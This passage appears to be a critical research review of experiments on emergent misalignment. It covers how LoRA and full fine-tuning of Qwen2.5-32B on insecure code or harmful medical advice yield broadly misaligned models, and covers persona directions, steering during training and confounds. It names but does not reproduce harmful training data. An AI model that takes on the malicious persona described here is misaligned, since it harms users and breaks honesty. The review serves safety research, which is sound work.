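enrichment = d‖PᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here d is the number of dimensions and ‖ΔW‖² is the update's energy. A random direction would give a value of 1. In the instruct model, the value was 3.7 after LoRA training on insecure code, 1.7 after LoRA training on secure code, and about 1.4 after full fine-tuning on either dataset.

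Drake and Eberstadt's interpretation that LoRA builds its change along the persona direction P is too strong for an enrichment of 3.7. With 5,120 dimensions, that enrichment means that about 0.07% of the update's energy lies along P. A small component can have a large effect, but the measurement doesn't describe the other 99.9% of the update. P also came from the answers of LoRA-trained models, which gives LoRA an advantage in the comparison. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted the same enrichment on the persona vector built from prompts, which doesn't have this problem, but every model scored between 1.0 and 1.5.

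Full fine-tuning might also activate the persona, but with thousands of weaker directions cancelling it out. To test this more directly, Drake and Eberstadt kept only the R strongest singular directions of the full update and measured the resulting shift in activations. The shift's cosine with P was −0.12 at R = 1, −0.08 at R = 32, and negative at every other rank they tried. For a rank-32 adapter, the cosine was +0.14. Cutting a full update down to low rank therefore doesn't recover what a low-rank adapter learns, at least along this direction.

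Full fine-tuning also didn't pass through a misaligned phase. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.75% at eight checkpoints from step 11 onwards. The size of the update didn't explain the result either. When a penalty kept the weights close to their starting values, misalignment stayed near 1% or below, and the model stopped writing insecure code.

### Medical advice misaligns both

Full fine-tuning does not prevent emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison with a dataset of harmful medical advice from Turner and colleagues.

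| Training data (instruct model, one seed) | Rank-32 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

With medical advice, the choice between low-rank and full fine-tuning barely matters. Medical advice is openly harmful and insecure code is not, but that does not seem to explain the difference. A judge rated how explicit the harm was in four datasets. Advice on extreme sports was the most explicit, yet full fine-tuning on it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers. Risky financial advice produced 13.9%, and the medical advice, which was less explicit than either, produced the most.

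Drake and Eberstadt propose that whether fine-tuning causes general misalignment depends jointly on the method's capacity and on how far the task lies from general misalignment in the model's own representations. Giving bad medical advice is close to being a malicious assistant, so a model that learns to do it ends up near that persona whatever the training method. Writing insecure code is further away. A model can learn it separately if the method has enough capacity, but with a small adapter it learns the task by adopting the malicious persona.

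Their direct measurement of distance hardly separates the datasets, so they instead measured how much the training loss changes when they push the fully fine-tuned models' activations along P. The change was about 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine, and the datasets rank in the same order by misalignment rate. Four items would match a given order by chance one time in 24. The measurement also uses models that have already finished training, so it doesn't yet predict misalignment in advance. In the original model, moving towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), but also on secure code (slope −0.37). Because this shortcut helps almost as much with secure code, it doesn't explain very well why insecure code misaligns the model but secure code doesn't.

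The account implied that LoRA training on medical advice would also cause broad misalignment, and Drake and Eberstadt later ran that experiment and found that it did. However, most rival explanations would have implied the same result.

A simpler measure of distance, based on whether the training and test prompts make the same kind of request, might work as well. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA models on combinations of three subjects and four kinds of request, such as requests for advice or summaries. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts of the same kind than to prompts on the same subject. Several of the eight test questions from Betley and colleagues ask for advice, for instance about money or a marriage, so models trained on medical advice may score highly partly because their training data resembles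 the test.

### Steering away during training can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt found that keeping the model away from the persona during training increased misalignment, although this would seem a natural way to prevent it if the persona is the cause. While fully fine-tuning on the medical advice, they subtracted the persona direction for that dataset from the activations in three layers throughout training, then stopped before testing. Misalignment rose from 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a 7B model, averaged over three seeds each. Subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered misalignment.

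For example, suppose training loss is lowest when the activation along the persona direction is 1. If the intervention subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to supply 3 to reach that total. When the intervention ends, the activation is 3 instead of 1.

A similar idea worked on insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt erased the component along P while training a rank-32 adapter, misaligned answers fell from 4.8% to 1.6%, with similar drops on two more seeds. They attribute the opposite result on medical advice to the persona being part of the solution there, whereas for insecure code it is a shortcut the model can do without.

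But the two experiments also used different interventions. Training can offset the subtraction of a fixed amount by making the component larger, but it can't offset erasure, which sets the component to zero whatever its size. The opposite results might therefore come from the interventions rather than the data or the training method. Erasing the direction during medical training, or subtracting it during insecure-code training with LoRA, would distinguish these explanations.

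### How far the contrast can be trusted

The main LoRA and full fine-tuning runs differed in more than the number of trainable weights. LoRA used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, its own training code and a single small machine, while full fine-tuning used 2 × 10⁻⁵, a standard library and eight large processors. Drake and Eberstadt controlled for most of these differences by retraining LoRA with the full fine-tuning code, optimiser and learning rate. The retrained LoRA model still gave misaligned answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning.

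They also tried other learning rates for full fine-tuning, again for a single pass over the data, to check whether 2 × 10⁻⁵ was a sensible choice.

| Full fine-tuning learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned answers out of 800 | Prose answers | Misaligned share of prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.159 | 6 | 196 | 3.1% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.178 | 7 | 429 | 1.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (main runs) | 0.202 | 1 | 87 | 1.1% |
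| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.277 | 0 | 7 | 0.0% |

The loss rises with the learning rate, so the main full fine-tuning runs probably used too high a rate. They ended with a higher loss than LoRA, which reached 0.16 to 0.17 with the same code. Full fine-tuning has far more capacity but fitted the data less well, so these runs are a questionable basis for an argument about capacity.

The fairest comparison is at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, where the losses match. There, full fine-tuning gave 6 misaligned answers and LoRA gave 28. The gap is real, but the ratio is about half the headline figure and may be smaller still, because only prose answers can count as misaligned and most of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were code. Its 6 misaligned answers were 3.1% of its 196 prose answers, compared with 6.6% for the rank-32 adapter in the main runs. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, where there are more prose answers to judge,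 the difference is about fourfold.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the format problem on the coding version of the model by prompting it to reason in words first. About 90% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were then prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. LoRA training of the same coding model had produced 4% misaligned answers without such a prompt. This makes it unlikely that code answers were hiding much misalignment.

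A more basic doubt is whether full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code. In the run Drake and Eberstadt followed through training, 10.8% of the final model's code was insecure, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on secure code. A later evaluation with three seeds found a clearer but still modest difference, 19.5% compared with 13.7%. Drake and Eberstadt describe full fine-tuning as building a dedicated circuit for insecure code, but given these figures, the model may have only partly learned to write it, which would have left it less to generalise from.

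All the clear evidence comes from one model family, and mostly from one size. With the same recipe, rank made no difference in the 7B and 14B models, where misalignment was about 2% or less. An adapter on Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for its control. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned on both seeds, and three more did on one seed. Their adapters were trained for 43 large steps instead of 750 small ones, so the amounts of training aren't comparable, but low rank clearly doesn't guarantee emergent misalignment.

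GPT-4o might be a counterexample in the other direction. Betley and colleagues were sure that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small set of parameters, but Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, describe it as full-weight training. They used it to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, and average alignment scores fell from about 93 out of 100 to 68 and 42. If they are right about the service, full fine-tuning on insecure code can cause severe misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt reply that insecure code might lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o. That is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance, and an explanation that allows a different distance for each model is hard to refute.

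### Is the broad lesson always the easier one?

There is another explanation besides the capacity hypothesis, and it doesn't involve adapters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that training favours the general solution. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only within the training topic, but this required an extra loss term that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to random disturbances. If this held for every method and dataset, extra capacity wouldn't help, because training would still produce the general solution even when the model had room for the narrow one.

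For harmful advice, this seems to hold across a wide range of sizes. Turner and colleagues got emergent misalignment from bad medical advice with a single rank-1 adapter, and Drake and Eberstadt got similar rates from a rank-32 adapter and full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo and colleagues also found emergent misalignment under full fine-tuning in a 14B Qwen model and a 12B Gemma model, again with openly harmful text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained with LoRA on several datasets and found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. When they varied the learning-rate schedule on risky financial advice, no run combined an equal or lower loss with clearly better behaviour.

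Insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B doesn't follow this pattern. Without an extra loss term, the rank-64 adapters reached a lower loss than the rank-1 adapters and, at the two higher learning rates, were much less misaligned. This shows that less misaligned solutions with a lower loss exist, and that ordinary training finds them when the adapter is large enough. It doesn't show that the general solution has a higher loss at rank 64, since nobody trained both solutions at each rank and compared them. The preference for the general solution therefore seems to depend on adapter size for some data and not for others.

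### Using an adapter to stand in for full fine-tuning

For insecure code, a rank-32 adapter would have misled anyone using it to learn how full fine-tuning changes Qwen2.5-32B's behaviour, even before they studied the mechanisms. A researcher could have interpreted the adapter correctly, found a persona direction, confirmed it by ablation, and still have been wrong to expect the same in the fully fine-tuned model.

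For medical advice, the adapter predicts the behaviour well, but the mechanism may still differ. When Drake and Eberstadt cut the full medical update down to its strongest directions, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more of them, up to 256. The full update spreads the behaviour over many directions, although Turner and colleagues could produce it with one. Removing the fully fine-tuned medical model's own persona direction from its activations halved its misalignment, from 21% to 10%. Removing the direction from insecure-code adapters had no such effect, but this can't be attributed to the adapter alone because the training data also differed.

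Much of what researchers know about emergent misalignment comes from experiments with adapters. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced it by adapting a single layer, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets using rank-32 LoRA throughout. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), which looks for ways to repair harmful training data, relies mainly on a rank-1 adapter in one layer of a 14B model. Its training data is bad medical advice, for which low-rank and full fine-tuning at least produce similar behaviour. It would be riskier to generalise to full fine-tuning from a repair tested only on insecure code with LoRA, because the fully fine-tuned model might not have the fault the repair is meant to fix.
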